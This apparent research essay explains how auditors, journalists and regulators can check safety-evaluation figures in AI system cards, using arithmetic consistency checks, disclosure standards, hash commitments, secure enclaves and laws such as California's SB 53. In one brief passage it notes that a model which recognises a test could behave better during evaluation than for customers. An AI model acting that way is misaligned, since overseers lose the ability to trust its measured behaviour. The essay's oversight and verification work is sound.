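| Regrading | Every answer with its grade | No item-level data |

A reader can sometimes estimate a number that a developer leaves out. Anthropic's card didn't say how many answers its multilingual test collected, but the margins of error implied roughly 19,000 per setting. The reader still loses one check, because they can't use the same margin both to estimate the number of answers and to check it.

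The number of prompts and the number of runs are the easiest items in the table to supply, since they add only a few characters to a caption. Without them, a reader can do little with the first three checks.

### One percentage, several possible records

Suppose two developers each test a model on 20 harmful prompts. Both models' answers are on file, together with the grades.

| What the model did | Grade on file | Developer A | Developer B |
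|---|---|---|---|
| Declined | Refusal | 18 | 16 |
| Gave harmful help | Refusal | 0 | 2 |
| Gave harmful help | Failure | 2 | 2 |
| **Published refusal rate** | | **90.0%** | **90.0%** |

Developer A graded all 20 answers correctly and counted 18 refusals. Developer B also reported 18 out of 20, but somebody there had changed two failures to refusals, so the true refusal rate is 80% and B's model gave harmful help twice as often as A's. The two cards would be identical, and both results would pass the GRIM test and have a 95% margin of ±13.1 points by the simple formula.

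Readers would need to see the answers, not just the grades, to detect the change, because each developer's grade file would contain 18 refusals and two failures. The change at Developer B might be an honest mistake, since a grader with badly written instructions could count any answer that opens with a warning as a refusal.

A third developer, Developer C, could skip the test. It decides that 190 refusals out of 200 would look good, reports 95.0%, and calculates the matching margin of error, ±3.0 points. For a breakdown by topic, it makes up four groups of 50 prompts with 47, 48, 47 and 48 refusals, which add up to 190. If it wants to show five separate runs, it can randomly generate scores with a believable spread.

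All of these numbers pass the checks. Checks on a single document can show only that some set of records could have produced the published figures, and Developer C began by inventing such a set. People caught by these checks have usually invented the summary figures without working out the counts behind them.

A re-test could still expose the invented figure if it is far from the truth. An outsider with 200 similar prompts would almost certainly find a significant gap if C's model really refuses 85% of such requests, but would have less than a one-in-ten chance of finding one if the model refuses 93%.

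### What patient data revealed in medicine

John Carlisle, who devised the test for baseline tables and was an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, measured how much more false data he could find when he had the raw data. He examined all 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) reports false data in 67 of the 153 trials (44%) for which he had a spreadsheet of individual patients, and in 6 of the other 373 (2%).

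"False" covers copied tables, repeated blocks of numbers, impossible values and wrong calculations, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Carlisle called a trial a "zombie" if he thought the false data fatally flawed it. He judged 26% of the trials with spreadsheets to be zombies, compared with 1% of those without.

A typical spreadsheet gave Carlisle about 4,600 cells to examine, while a typical paper gives ten averages with their standard deviations for the patients' condition before treatment. He coloured the cells by value, looked for repeated sequences and recalculated the published results. In one spreadsheet of 536 rows and 91 columns, he could see the copied segments only after he sorted the patients by age, height and weight. The journal had already published that trial, after five revisions.

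His own summary-based test would have missed 61 of the 73 trials with false data, because their combined baseline p-values were above 0.01, the threshold at which another journal had chosen to investigate.

Summaries were occasionally enough to detect a problem. One trial reported 32 rates, such as 26 out of 100 and 66 out of 100, and every count was even. If odd and even counts were equally likely and independent, that would happen about once in four billion trials. Some of the counts were probably related, but if only 16 were independent, those 16 would still all be even only about once in 65,000 trials.

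The comparison between 44% and 2% exaggerates the value of raw data, because Carlisle didn't choose at random which trials to request it for. Until early 2019 he requested spreadsheets for only 16 of 314 trials, mainly ones that already looked suspicious, for instance because an author had submitted false data before. From then on the journal requested them routinely, but only from the countries that submitted the most trials: Egypt, mainland China, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. If false data was more common in the selected trials, he would have found it at a higher rate even without the spreadsheets.

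The policy change allows a fairer comparison because it affected the same countries at a known time. Carlisle's table lists the trials from the five countries that submitted the most.

| Trials from the five countries | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 179 | 115 |
| With spreadsheets | 13 (7%) | 99 (86%) |
| With false data | 12 (7%) | 44 (38%) |

Researchers in these countries are unlikely to have become five times more careless or dishonest within a year or so, so access to the spreadsheets is the best explanation for most of the increase. Some doubt remains because Carlisle judged every trial himself, knew which ones had spreadsheets and may have searched harder as he grew more worried. A cleaner study would ask for data from every trial regardless of its origin. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) describes nine months of such requests at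 the same journal, covering every trial that went to peer review, but their purpose was to learn how often researchers would share their data.

Having the raw data doesn't guarantee that outsiders will detect a problem either. In one case Carlisle didn't notice repeated sequences until the paper's fourth revision, and the researchers then explained that a medical student had made up the numbers.

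Software records the results of AI tests, so patterns left by copying and pasting in a spreadsheet are probably rarer in the data behind system cards than in clinical trial data. Lost attempts, duplicated prompts, mixed snapshots and grader mistakes are more likely, and all would be fairly easy to find in an item-level file. But deliberate fabrication would be easier to hide than in a clinical trial, because a language model can write a thousand convincing refusals for very little money. Nobody seems to have measured how many errors the item-level data behind system cards would reveal, and Carlisle's percentages can't be used to estimate the number.

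### How much developers disclose

The broadest measurement comes from *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which covers AI tests in general. The paper presents a public tool that gathers results from leaderboards, testing projects and developers, matches different names for the same model or benchmark, and flags missing information. Its list of what a good report should contain is based on a review of 52 papers and interviews with people who run or use AI tests. The tool holds about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

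They first checked whether an outsider would have the minimum information needed to rerun a test. For ordinary tests, they required only the model's temperature (a setting that controls how random its answers are) and the maximum length of an answer. For tests of agents, they also required details such as the test's plan and limits. At least one of these was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method. The plan and limits were missing for every agent test.

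For the 180 model-benchmark pairs in the collection with results from both developers and outside testers, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. Some of the missing settings may appear in a system card without having reached the database, so these figures are better evidence about the public record as a whole than about any one document.

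Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs had only one reporter, so there was no second score to compare. That reporter was often an outside tester. Among safety benchmarks, 0.8% of the reporting came from developers alone, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks.

Where at least two organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups, or 51.9%. The 5% threshold does not account for chance. If two testers each used 200 different questions and the model's true score was 80%, their results would differ by more than five points about 21% of the time. Their results would be closer if they used the same questions. Differences in setup could explain many of the other gaps, but nobody can check because the settings are missing. The 51.9% also comes from a small and unusual group. Among all pairs with more than one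 reporter, 7.2% showed a gap that large.

For safety tests specifically, the most detailed yardstick is STREAM, the standard for reporting chemical and biological tests that McCaslin and colleagues developed with 23 experts. It has 28 criteria, of which at most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives. They fall into six groups:

- **Relevance:** the threat that the test addresses, the results that would confirm or rule out a dangerous ability, and a sample question with an answer.
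- **Construction and grading:** the number of items, the scoring method, the quality control, and who or what graded the answers.
- **Setup:** the exact model version, the active safeguards, and the methods used to get the model's best performance.
- **Results:** an average or maximum, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- **Comparison:** how human experts performed, or why such a comparison would be unsuitable.
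- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, any disagreements, and the time allowed for interpreting the results before release.

The number of items, the number of runs and the uncertainty are what a reader needs for the GRIM test and the margin check, although the standard wasn't written for that purpose.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the criteria to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts scored most tests independently, all three analysts then settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only partly met by any report, and seven were met by none. All three reports lacked a sample question,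 a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

Individual tests met fewer criteria than this combined tally suggests. The best-documented test in the Opus 4 report at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria, and the best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. Reed and colleagues chose these companies because they were among the most open, so the typical report at the time was probably worse.

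In one of their examples, OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used the easier, single-answer version of the test. SecureBio later found that o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35% on the harder version. The 59% wasn't wrong, but OpenAI's report didn't warn readers that the easier version might not distinguish between the models.

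Nobody appears to have repeated this exercise on the 2026 reports. Reed and colleagues thought reporting seemed to be getting more detailed, and some recent cards are very detailed. But Anthropic's September 2026 card still omitted the number of prompts in its main test of harmful requests.

More data wouldn't fix every weakness. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) complained that companies published strong results on dangerous tasks and then declared the model safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. OpenAI, for example, reported that o3 matched or beat human experts on several biology tests but concluded that the model hadn't reached the company's threshold for high risk. A reader could have every transcript from those tests and still not know why OpenAI drew that conclusion. Reed and colleagues found the same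 omission in all three reports.

Stein-Perlman's other complaint was that companies tested their models badly and therefore underestimated them. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had got 0.51 from the same model, though Anthropic warned that the scores weren't directly comparable. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on a similar test and later raised this to about 0.72 by letting the model make several attempts. If 0.15 were a simple success rate, the chance of at least one success in eight independent attempts would be 1 − 0.85⁸, or about 0.73. With the result of every attempt, a reader could have calculated both of Google DeepMind's numbers from the start.

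Stein-Perlman admits to hand-picking these examples because the public information was too limited for a systematic analysis. They show that low scores on dangerous tasks can result from weak testing, but not how often this happens.

### Why developers withhold data

The most serious reason to withhold raw data is that it may contain hazardous content. A test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon may need questions and answers that describe how to make one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, proposes three levels of disclosure in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. Developers would publish the research question, general methods, main findings, limitations, and sample tasks with anything dangerous removed. They would share detailed methods and threat descriptions only with trusted experts. Training data,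 private test sets and a model's specific weaknesses would stay with the developer and the few others who need them, such as a government agency.

Some experts consulted by the Forum wanted developers to be more open when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. That seems right, because the answers of a model without the ability reveal little dangerous information, and the public is relying on the test being sound.

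Developers and testers also want to keep questions out of future training data. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends withholding a large part of any test set for this reason. Testers sometimes withhold questions from developers, too. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would have retained the private questions.

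Publishing transcripts of real conversations, such as those OpenAI used to measure GPT-5's behaviour, could expose users' personal details. Developers also have trade secrets to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that training a leading model costs tens of millions of dollars, which gives the owner a strong reason to guard its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may also see commercial value in their methods for getting the best performance out of a model.

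These are good reasons to withhold weights, dangerous questions and some transcripts, but not to withhold the number of prompts. Nobody can build a weapon or train a model from knowing that a test had 200 items and that the developer ran it five times, or from a file that lists each item by an arbitrary number and gives only its grade in each run.

Developers have another motive for withholding detailed data, since publishing it would make their mistakes easier to find. Outsiders can't tell from an omission how much this motive contributed.

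### Disclosing part of the record

Even a file of grades without questions or answers would resolve many of the uncertainties in published cards. A reader could count the lost attempts, see whether the developer had averaged by prompt or by attempt, measure how strongly repeated answers resemble one another, and calculate a proper margin of error. The reader would still have to trust that each grade matched the answer, as the example of Developer B shows.

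*Rollout Cards* (2026) proposes a more complete format for reporting tests of agents, in which the developer publishes the records of each run, the scoring rule behind every reported number, and a list of what that rule leaves out. That list would have explained the 83.20% refusal rate in Claude Code if the cause was a few lost attempts. An accompanying program checks that the files are complete and unaltered, but it can't verify that their original contents were truthful.

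Transcripts let someone check the grades, and a sample may be enough. Suppose the card for the invented 200-prompt test reports 188 refusals, but six of those were failures. An auditor who reads 30 of the 188 at random has a 65% chance of finding at least one of the six. Reading 60 raises the chance to 90%. If all 60 are genuine refusals, the auditor still can't rule out, at 95% confidence, seven wrong grades among the other 128, so the true refusal rate could be as low as 90.5% instead of 94%.

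This works only if the auditor chooses the sample. Examples the developer selects can show what kind of answer the grader accepted, but not how common mistakes are.

When transcripts are too dangerous to publish, a developer can show them to an outsider in confidence. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the system card then include a statement from that outsider. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes three levels of access to a company's internal results. At the lowest, the company makes statements about its internal test runs, including any conflicting results. At the next level it adds the methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals, and at the highest it provides full reports and transcripts of attacks on the model. Even at the lowest level, a statement that no internal run contradicted the published result would address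 selective reporting, which outsiders can't rule out by checking the published arithmetic.

Confidential access to a model is fairly common, but it differs from access to the developer's records. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026, with the filters for biological content switched off. It used its own tests, so the results are good independent evidence of what the model knows but can't confirm any particular figure from OpenAI. A week is also a short time to examine a model.

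The public has to trust the auditor instead of the developer, and the auditor may depend on the developer for access or money. SecureBio follows published rules on independence and releases some reports separately from the developers. But *Audit Cards* found that most evaluation reports omit the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the kind of access they had. Unless a law requires access, the developer can also choose its auditor and refuse a request for the underlying records.

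*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the strength of safety claims in papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, depend on how much evidence others can examine. Researchers who publish their prompts, code and grading rules could make ordinary empirical claims. Those who show the evidence only to a confidential panel could make strong but qualified ones. Researchers who can't show it to anyone could still describe their results, but couldn't use them to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release.

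This would end the current advantage of secrecy, which is that an unverifiable claim can seem as firm as a verifiable one. It would also penalise an honest developer whose evidence is too dangerous to show even to a confidential panel. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Claude Mythos Preview as an example of the current gap. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside bodies tested the model, but key parts of the risk assessment remain redacted.

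### Commitments made before the test

Selective reporting is easiest when nobody outside the company knows what it planned to measure. A developer could publish its plan before testing, including the number of prompts and runs, the model snapshot, the grading instructions and the score that would change its conclusion. Readers could then check whether the card includes each planned result. Scientists call this preregistration, and one of the STREAM criteria covers it. In the collection that Reuel and colleagues assembled, the field for a link to such a plan was empty for every benchmark.

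A developer can commit to its prompts and grading rules before a test without making them public. It puts them in a file, adds a long random string, and publishes only the file's hash. The random string keeps outsiders from checking guesses about the contents against the hash. After the test, the developer shows the file to an auditor, who calculates the hash again. If the two hashes match, the developer hasn't changed the file since publishing the hash.

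The same method protects a sample of transcripts. If the developer publishes a hash of each answer and grade before the auditor picks 60 transcripts, the auditor can detect whether the developer later rewrote any unfavorable ones.

A matching hash is evidence only that a file stayed the same. The developer might have published hashes for ten different plans and later revealed only the one that went best. Readers can guard against this by insisting that the developer account for every hash it publishes. The developer might also have run the test privately before publishing the plan, which is harder to prevent as long as it has the questions and the model on its own computers.

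### Proof from hardware and mathematics

Some processors contain a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment or secure enclave, whose contents even the owner of the computer isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used one to test a model for an auditor and a developer who don't trust each other. It works as follows:

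1. The developer sends its encrypted model to the enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted questions and grading program.
2. The enclave calculates a hash of each and runs the test.
3. The chip signs a statement that links those hashes to the score, and the statement goes into a public log.
4. When customers later use the model inside an enclave, they can check that its hash matches the one in the log.

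The last step would let outsiders confirm which model they are using, which they can't do now. The signed statement would also rule out some honest mistakes, such as attaching a score to the wrong model.

Schnabl and colleagues tested their prototype with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, using a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, a very small model by current standards. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. Their summary puts the cost at 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but their price table gives $5.80 per 100,000 tokens for the enclave and $0.12 for the graphics processor, a ratio of about 48. The 21.7 figure matches the ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave, so the summary seems to use the wrong comparison. They expect a version built on newer graphics processors to cost about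 five times as much as normal use.

Leading developers have also tried the idea. In 2024 Anthropic and the UK's AISI held a trial with the nonprofit OpenMined, but the trial used public questions and an old public model, GPT-2. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a pilot on a Gemini model in which the outside testers couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* calls this pilot the first of its kind. The US government's AI testing centre is working with OpenMined on similar methods, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

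Everyone involved still has to trust the maker of the hardware, and researchers have broken into such enclaves. In the Gemini pilot, Google supplied both the model and the cloud service, so the protections the testers relied on had to hold against Google itself. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on hardware from several makers. This gives more assurance that the score is right, but a flaw in any one of the systems could leak the questions or the model.

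A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that a calculation produced a certain result. Anyone can check it without trusting hardware or learning the secret inputs. A developer could use one to prove that a model with a particular hash gave particular answers, while keeping the weights private. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) combines many such certificates into a proof of a model's overall test score and demonstrates this on small and medium-sized models. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) proved results for an image classifier and left language models to future work.

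Proofs remain difficult for language models because each answer requires so many calculations. *NanoZK* (2026) estimates that checking a proof for a model with 12 layers and the width of the smallest GPT-2 would take about six minutes, or 30 seconds if a computer did 12 parts of the work at once. If each of the 200 answers in the invented test needed one such proof, checking them at six minutes each would take 20 hours. GPT-2, released in 2019, is probably thousands of times smaller than today's leading models. For now, secure hardware is the more practical choice for a system card.

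Both methods certify that a calculation took place as described, but it may still be a bad test. If the grading program counts any answer with a warning as a refusal, the chip will sign the inflated score. A signature on one result also doesn't show whether the developer obtained nine others. The auditor can prevent that by keeping the questions secret and requiring every run to appear in the public log, because the developer then can't rehearse the exact test in private. The developer could still train the model on similar questions, and a model that recognises the test could behave better in the enclave than it does for customers.

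## What auditors, journalists and regulators can do with a discrepancy

Until developers publish more of their records, an outsider who finds a discrepancy will usually have only the system card, a calculation and a way to contact the company. Turning these into a finding that others can rely on takes several more steps, most of which take longer than the calculation.

### From a discrepancy to a finding

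Suppose a developer reports that its model correctly answered 37.4% of 150 questions on hazardous biology, and says it would treat a score of 40% or more as a sign of dangerous ability. The reported score is impossible, because 56 correct answers would give 37.3% and 57 would give 38.0%.

Before telling anyone, the outsider should confirm the assumptions behind the check, which are that the grader marked every question right or wrong, all questions counted equally, the model took the test once and the developer rounded normally. An appendix or an earlier card may contain this information. Critics of medical papers often skip this step. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* notes that commenters on PubPeer tend to treat patients' ages as whole numbers. Researchers who calculate ages from dates of birth get fractions, so their averages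 can fail the GRIM test even when they are correct.

If the assumptions seem to hold, the outsider can list the innocent explanations and work out what each would mean for the true score. The developer may have meant to type 37.3% and made a mistake. Or a software fault may have lost some questions, and the developer left them out of the denominator. In that case, the two largest denominators that fit the reported score are 147, with 55 correct answers, and 139, with 52.

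| Explanation | Highest possible score on all 150 questions | Could it reach 40%? |
|---|---|---|
| Typing error for 37.3% | 37.3% | No |
| Three questions lost | 38.7% | No |
| Eleven questions lost | 42.0% | Yes |

The discrepancy could therefore change the safety conclusion only if the developer lost about 11 questions or more. With 11 missing, the model would have reached the threshold by getting at least eight of them right. If the software lost questions at random, the chance of the model doing so is about 2%. But if a safety filter cut off the most hazardous answers, the model may well have known the answers to most of the missing questions.

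The outsider can ask the developer how many questions it scored, how many the model got right, and what happened to the rest. Asking whether the developer stands by its results is much less useful, because it can say yes without checking anything. The outsider should include the calculation so that the developer can point out any wrong assumption. The outsider should also save a copy of the card before writing, in case the developer corrects it.

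Some developers won't reply, but their silence is only weak evidence of error or inflation. Most of the psychologists whom Brown and Heathers asked for data didn't supply it, and they probably didn't all have something to hide.

The published finding should include the calculation, the version of the card, the developer's reply or lack of one, and the effect on the safety conclusion. The wording should be conditional, as with any GRIM failure. Here the outsider could write that 37.4% is impossible if the developer scored all 150 questions once each as right or wrong. That claim stays true even if the developer later explains that it lost three questions.

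### How often a flag is right

Some checks can flag a sound report, and if most reports are sound, these false alarms can make up a large share of the flags. Suppose 10% of reports are materially wrong, meaning the error affects a conclusion about safety, and a check flags half of the wrong reports and 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 reports, it will flag 50 of the 100 wrong ones and 45 of the 900 sound ones. Only 50 of the 95 flagged reports, or about 53%, are materially wrong.

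In general, if b is the share of reports that are wrong, d the share of wrong reports that the check flags, and f the share of sound reports that it flags, then

P(wrong, given a flag) = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The result depends heavily on b, the base rate. With the same check, a flagged report would have a 17% chance of being wrong if the base rate were 2%, and 81% if it were 30%. Nobody knows the base rate for system cards, so the 10% is invented. It is close to the rate in psychology, where Nuijten and colleagues found a serious inconsistency in one in eight papers.

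Passing the check is only mildly reassuring. Of the 905 reports without a flag, 50 contain a material error, so passing lowers the chance of one from 10% to about 5.5%.

An independent second check helps a great deal. With the same success and false-alarm rates as the first, it will flag 25 of the 50 wrong reports and about two of the 45 sound ones, which raises the chance that a twice-flagged report is wrong to 92%. But many checks share an assumption. GRIM and the margin-of-error check both use the denominator, so a reader who has the wrong denominator may get two false alarms from one mistake. A re-test or a bar in a chart is a better second check because it doesn't depend on the denominator.

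These percentages are for errors of any kind, and the figures for dishonesty are much lower. If deception caused one in ten of the material errors, and the check caught deceptive errors as often as others, five of the 95 flagged reports would be deceptive, and a journalist who treated every flagged report as a lie would be wrong about 95% of the time.

### Many checks on one long card

A 200-page card may contain enough numbers for a hundred checks. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a completely accurate card will produce five false alarms on average. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

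The simplest method, called the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of checks. With 100 checks, the outsider would flag only results that chance would produce less than 0.05% of the time. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but it misses many real errors. In the earlier re-test example, chance would produce the eight failures in 200 attempts about 1.3% of the time. That is fairly good evidence if the outsider planned only that test, but it falls well short of the 0.05% threshold if the test was one of a hundred.

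The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flags, instead of trying to prevent all of them. The outsider ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position i with

i × 5% / (number of checks)

The outsider then finds the largest p-value that is no larger than its limit, and flags it along with all the smaller ones. Suppose that 100 checks give seven p-values below 0.05: 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0012, 0.0019, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.04. The limits for the first five positions are 0.0005, 0.0010, 0.0015, 0.0020 and 0.0025. The first four p-values are within their limits and the others aren't, so the method flags four results. Bonferroni's correction would flag two, and an outsider who made no correction would flag all seven.

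GRIM failures and subtotals that don't add up need neither correction, because chance can't produce them. They can be false alarms if the reader has misunderstood the test, and one misunderstanding can cause many failures at once. For example, the eight impossible Claude Code percentages all belonged to the three newer models, so they should probably count as one discrepancy until Anthropic explains them.

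The corrections work only if the outsider counts every check, including those that found nothing. A journalist who checks 50 cards and writes about the strangest number is selecting a result, much as a developer does by publishing the best of several runs. Both can guard against this by testing the finding on data they did not use to select it, such as results from a new set of prompts or the same table in the next card.

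### Do mechanical checks reward the appearance of rigour?

*Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (Hullman, 2026) criticizes a related use of automatic checks, in AI systems that help review scientific papers. Hullman accepts "integrity filtering", such as looking for plagiarism and fake citations or checking whether a paper's own data and code reproduce its results, but objects to using signs such as preregistration or robustness to rank papers by quality. Hullman argues that nobody has shown that these signs reliably identify good science, and that researchers will put more effort into whatever reviewers reward and less into things that are harder to measure, such as better theories.

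Most of the checks on system cards are integrity checks. They look for numbers that can't all be true, which are a defect whatever one thinks a good safety test looks like. But ranking developers by the number of inconsistencies found could reward them for disclosing less, because GRIM needs a denominator and a card without denominators can't fail it. Critics can catch much more in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card, for example, than in its September 2026 card, which omits the denominator for its main safety test. Such a ranking could also encourage developers to pay someone to make the arithmetic agree instead of paying for harder tests.

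The usual reply is that the checks only help people decide which reports to examine. In the 1,000-report example, flagged reports were almost ten times as likely to be wrong as the others, so an auditor with time to examine 95 reports should start with the flagged ones.

Hullman thinks this reply is insufficient because flags direct attention even when a person makes the final decision, and because authors adapt to the flags. Hullman recommends that anyone building such a tool specify what each signal indicates, under which assumptions, and which decision it should affect.

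That advice is practical for system cards too. When a card reports an impossible percentage, outsiders could ask only for the counts. They could make the same request when a denominator is missing, so that developers would gain nothing by leaving it out. Auditors could also spend part of their time on randomly chosen cards that passed every check, to learn how much the checks miss.

### Error, negligence and deception

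A wrong number may result from an honest slip, from carelessness or from a lie, and each explanation needs different evidence.

To show that a reported number is wrong, an outsider needs only the correct number and a reason to trust it. Either the developer's correction or the item-level data is usually enough.

Negligence means a failure to take reasonable care, so the evidence has to cover how the developer produced the number. An auditor would want to know whether anyone checked the table against the test records, whether staff had reported the fault before publication, and whether the developer had made the same mistake in an earlier card. The auditor also needs a standard of reasonable care to judge the developer's conduct against. A typing error in a 200-page document is poor evidence of negligence, but knowingly using a faulty grader is strong evidence.

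Proving deception requires evidence of what somebody knew, such as a draft with the correct number, a message about which runs to leave out, or testimony from an employee. Outsiders can almost never get such evidence from a card.

The direction of the errors is only weak evidence of intent. A deliberate lie is very unlikely when the error hurts the company, as in OpenAI's GPT-5 deception chart. If a system card had ten errors, each equally likely to help or hurt the developer, nine or more would help it only about 1% of the time. But the same pattern would appear if the developer looked for bugs only when results were unfavourable, which is closer to negligence than to lying.

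How the developer responds to hearing about the problem can be more revealing. Once a company has received a clear calculation, it can no longer say it was unaware of the discrepancy. If it then repeats the number in its next card without checking, carelessness becomes a much better explanation than an honest slip. This is another reason to send the calculation in writing and record the date.

### What a journalist can ask for

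Journalists can't compel a developer to answer questions. Their main leverage is publication, since a company may supply two counts rather than have its refusal reported. They can also ask outside testers about their results, compare archived cards, and have a statistician check the calculation before publishing it.

Employees may be able to explain a discrepancy, but California's new whistleblower rules don't specifically protect them if they tell the press. The rules protect staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report serious dangers or violations to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Other laws may protect some disclosures to journalists. The act containing these rules also exempts several kinds of confidential report from public records requests, including developers' reports of critical safety incidents and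 their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

### What an auditor can see

Auditors get access through a contract, so their most important negotiation takes place before anyone has found a discrepancy. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. They want auditors to have secure access to non-public information, which could include a model's internals, training records, records of company decisions, and interviews with staff. Auditors could view the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

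They propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavier reliance on information from the company | The best of current practice, recommended as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | More confidential access, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader view of the company's risks | Recommended as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
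| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An auditor who relies on the company's account may be able to explain an impossible percentage but not confirm the explanation. If the company says that it lost three questions, the auditor needs the original records to verify that. Even with those records, Brundage and colleagues judge that no audit can yet rule out serious deception. An auditor who says a number is correct should therefore also state the level of assurance.

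Brundage and colleagues also recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors in an audit without letting them influence its conclusions. A developer could point out that the auditor had used the wrong denominator, but couldn't have a finding removed just because it was embarrassing. They want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to choose their own measures instead of only confirming the company's. Audit findings should also expire when their assumptions stop being true, for instance after the company changes the model.

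### What the law requires

Regulators can compel answers, but the laws differ in what they cover and when they apply.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025 for general-purpose models, with fines from August 2, 2026 |
| False or misleading information | Banned in public statements about catastrophic risk | The Attorney General can sue over false statements | Fines for misleading replies to the Commission |
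| Access to test data | No specific right | May depend on future rules | The Commission can demand documents, information and access to the model |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's law is the most relevant to system cards. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, which they can do in a system card. They must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, but there is an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. An honest slip would probably qualify, but a statement that a developer sincerely believed after ignoring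 obvious warnings might not.

The ban is narrow because of how the law defines catastrophic risk. The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) limits the term to risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with certain weapons, a model committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. A false score on a bioweapons test could therefore break the law, but a false refusal rate for conversations about self-harm almost certainly wouldn't. The error must also be material, so a BrowseComp score that is wrong by one question would fall outside the ban both because the error is too small and because the test doesn't measure a catastrophic risk.

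The ban applies to every company that trains a sufficiently large model, but the penalties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect the penalties. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, legislators reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception. For a company with revenue just above the threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

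SB 53 gives neither the public nor the state a specific right to item-level data. If a developer redacts part of a required document, it must describe and justify the redaction where it can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A developer that never mentions how many prompts it used hasn't redacted anything, so this rule wouldn't help a reader who needs that number.

In a LessWrong discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one participant objected that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. Large developers must publish results, which limits this, but they only have to publish summaries, so a cautious lawyer could still advise them to publish fewer numbers.

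New York's governor signed amendments on March 27, 2026 that bring the RAISE Act closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody can use it yet (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). PolicyRisk, whose summary is the source for the penalties in the table, also notes that private citizens can't sue under the act. The state's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to write rules, which may determine how much detail about tests it can require.

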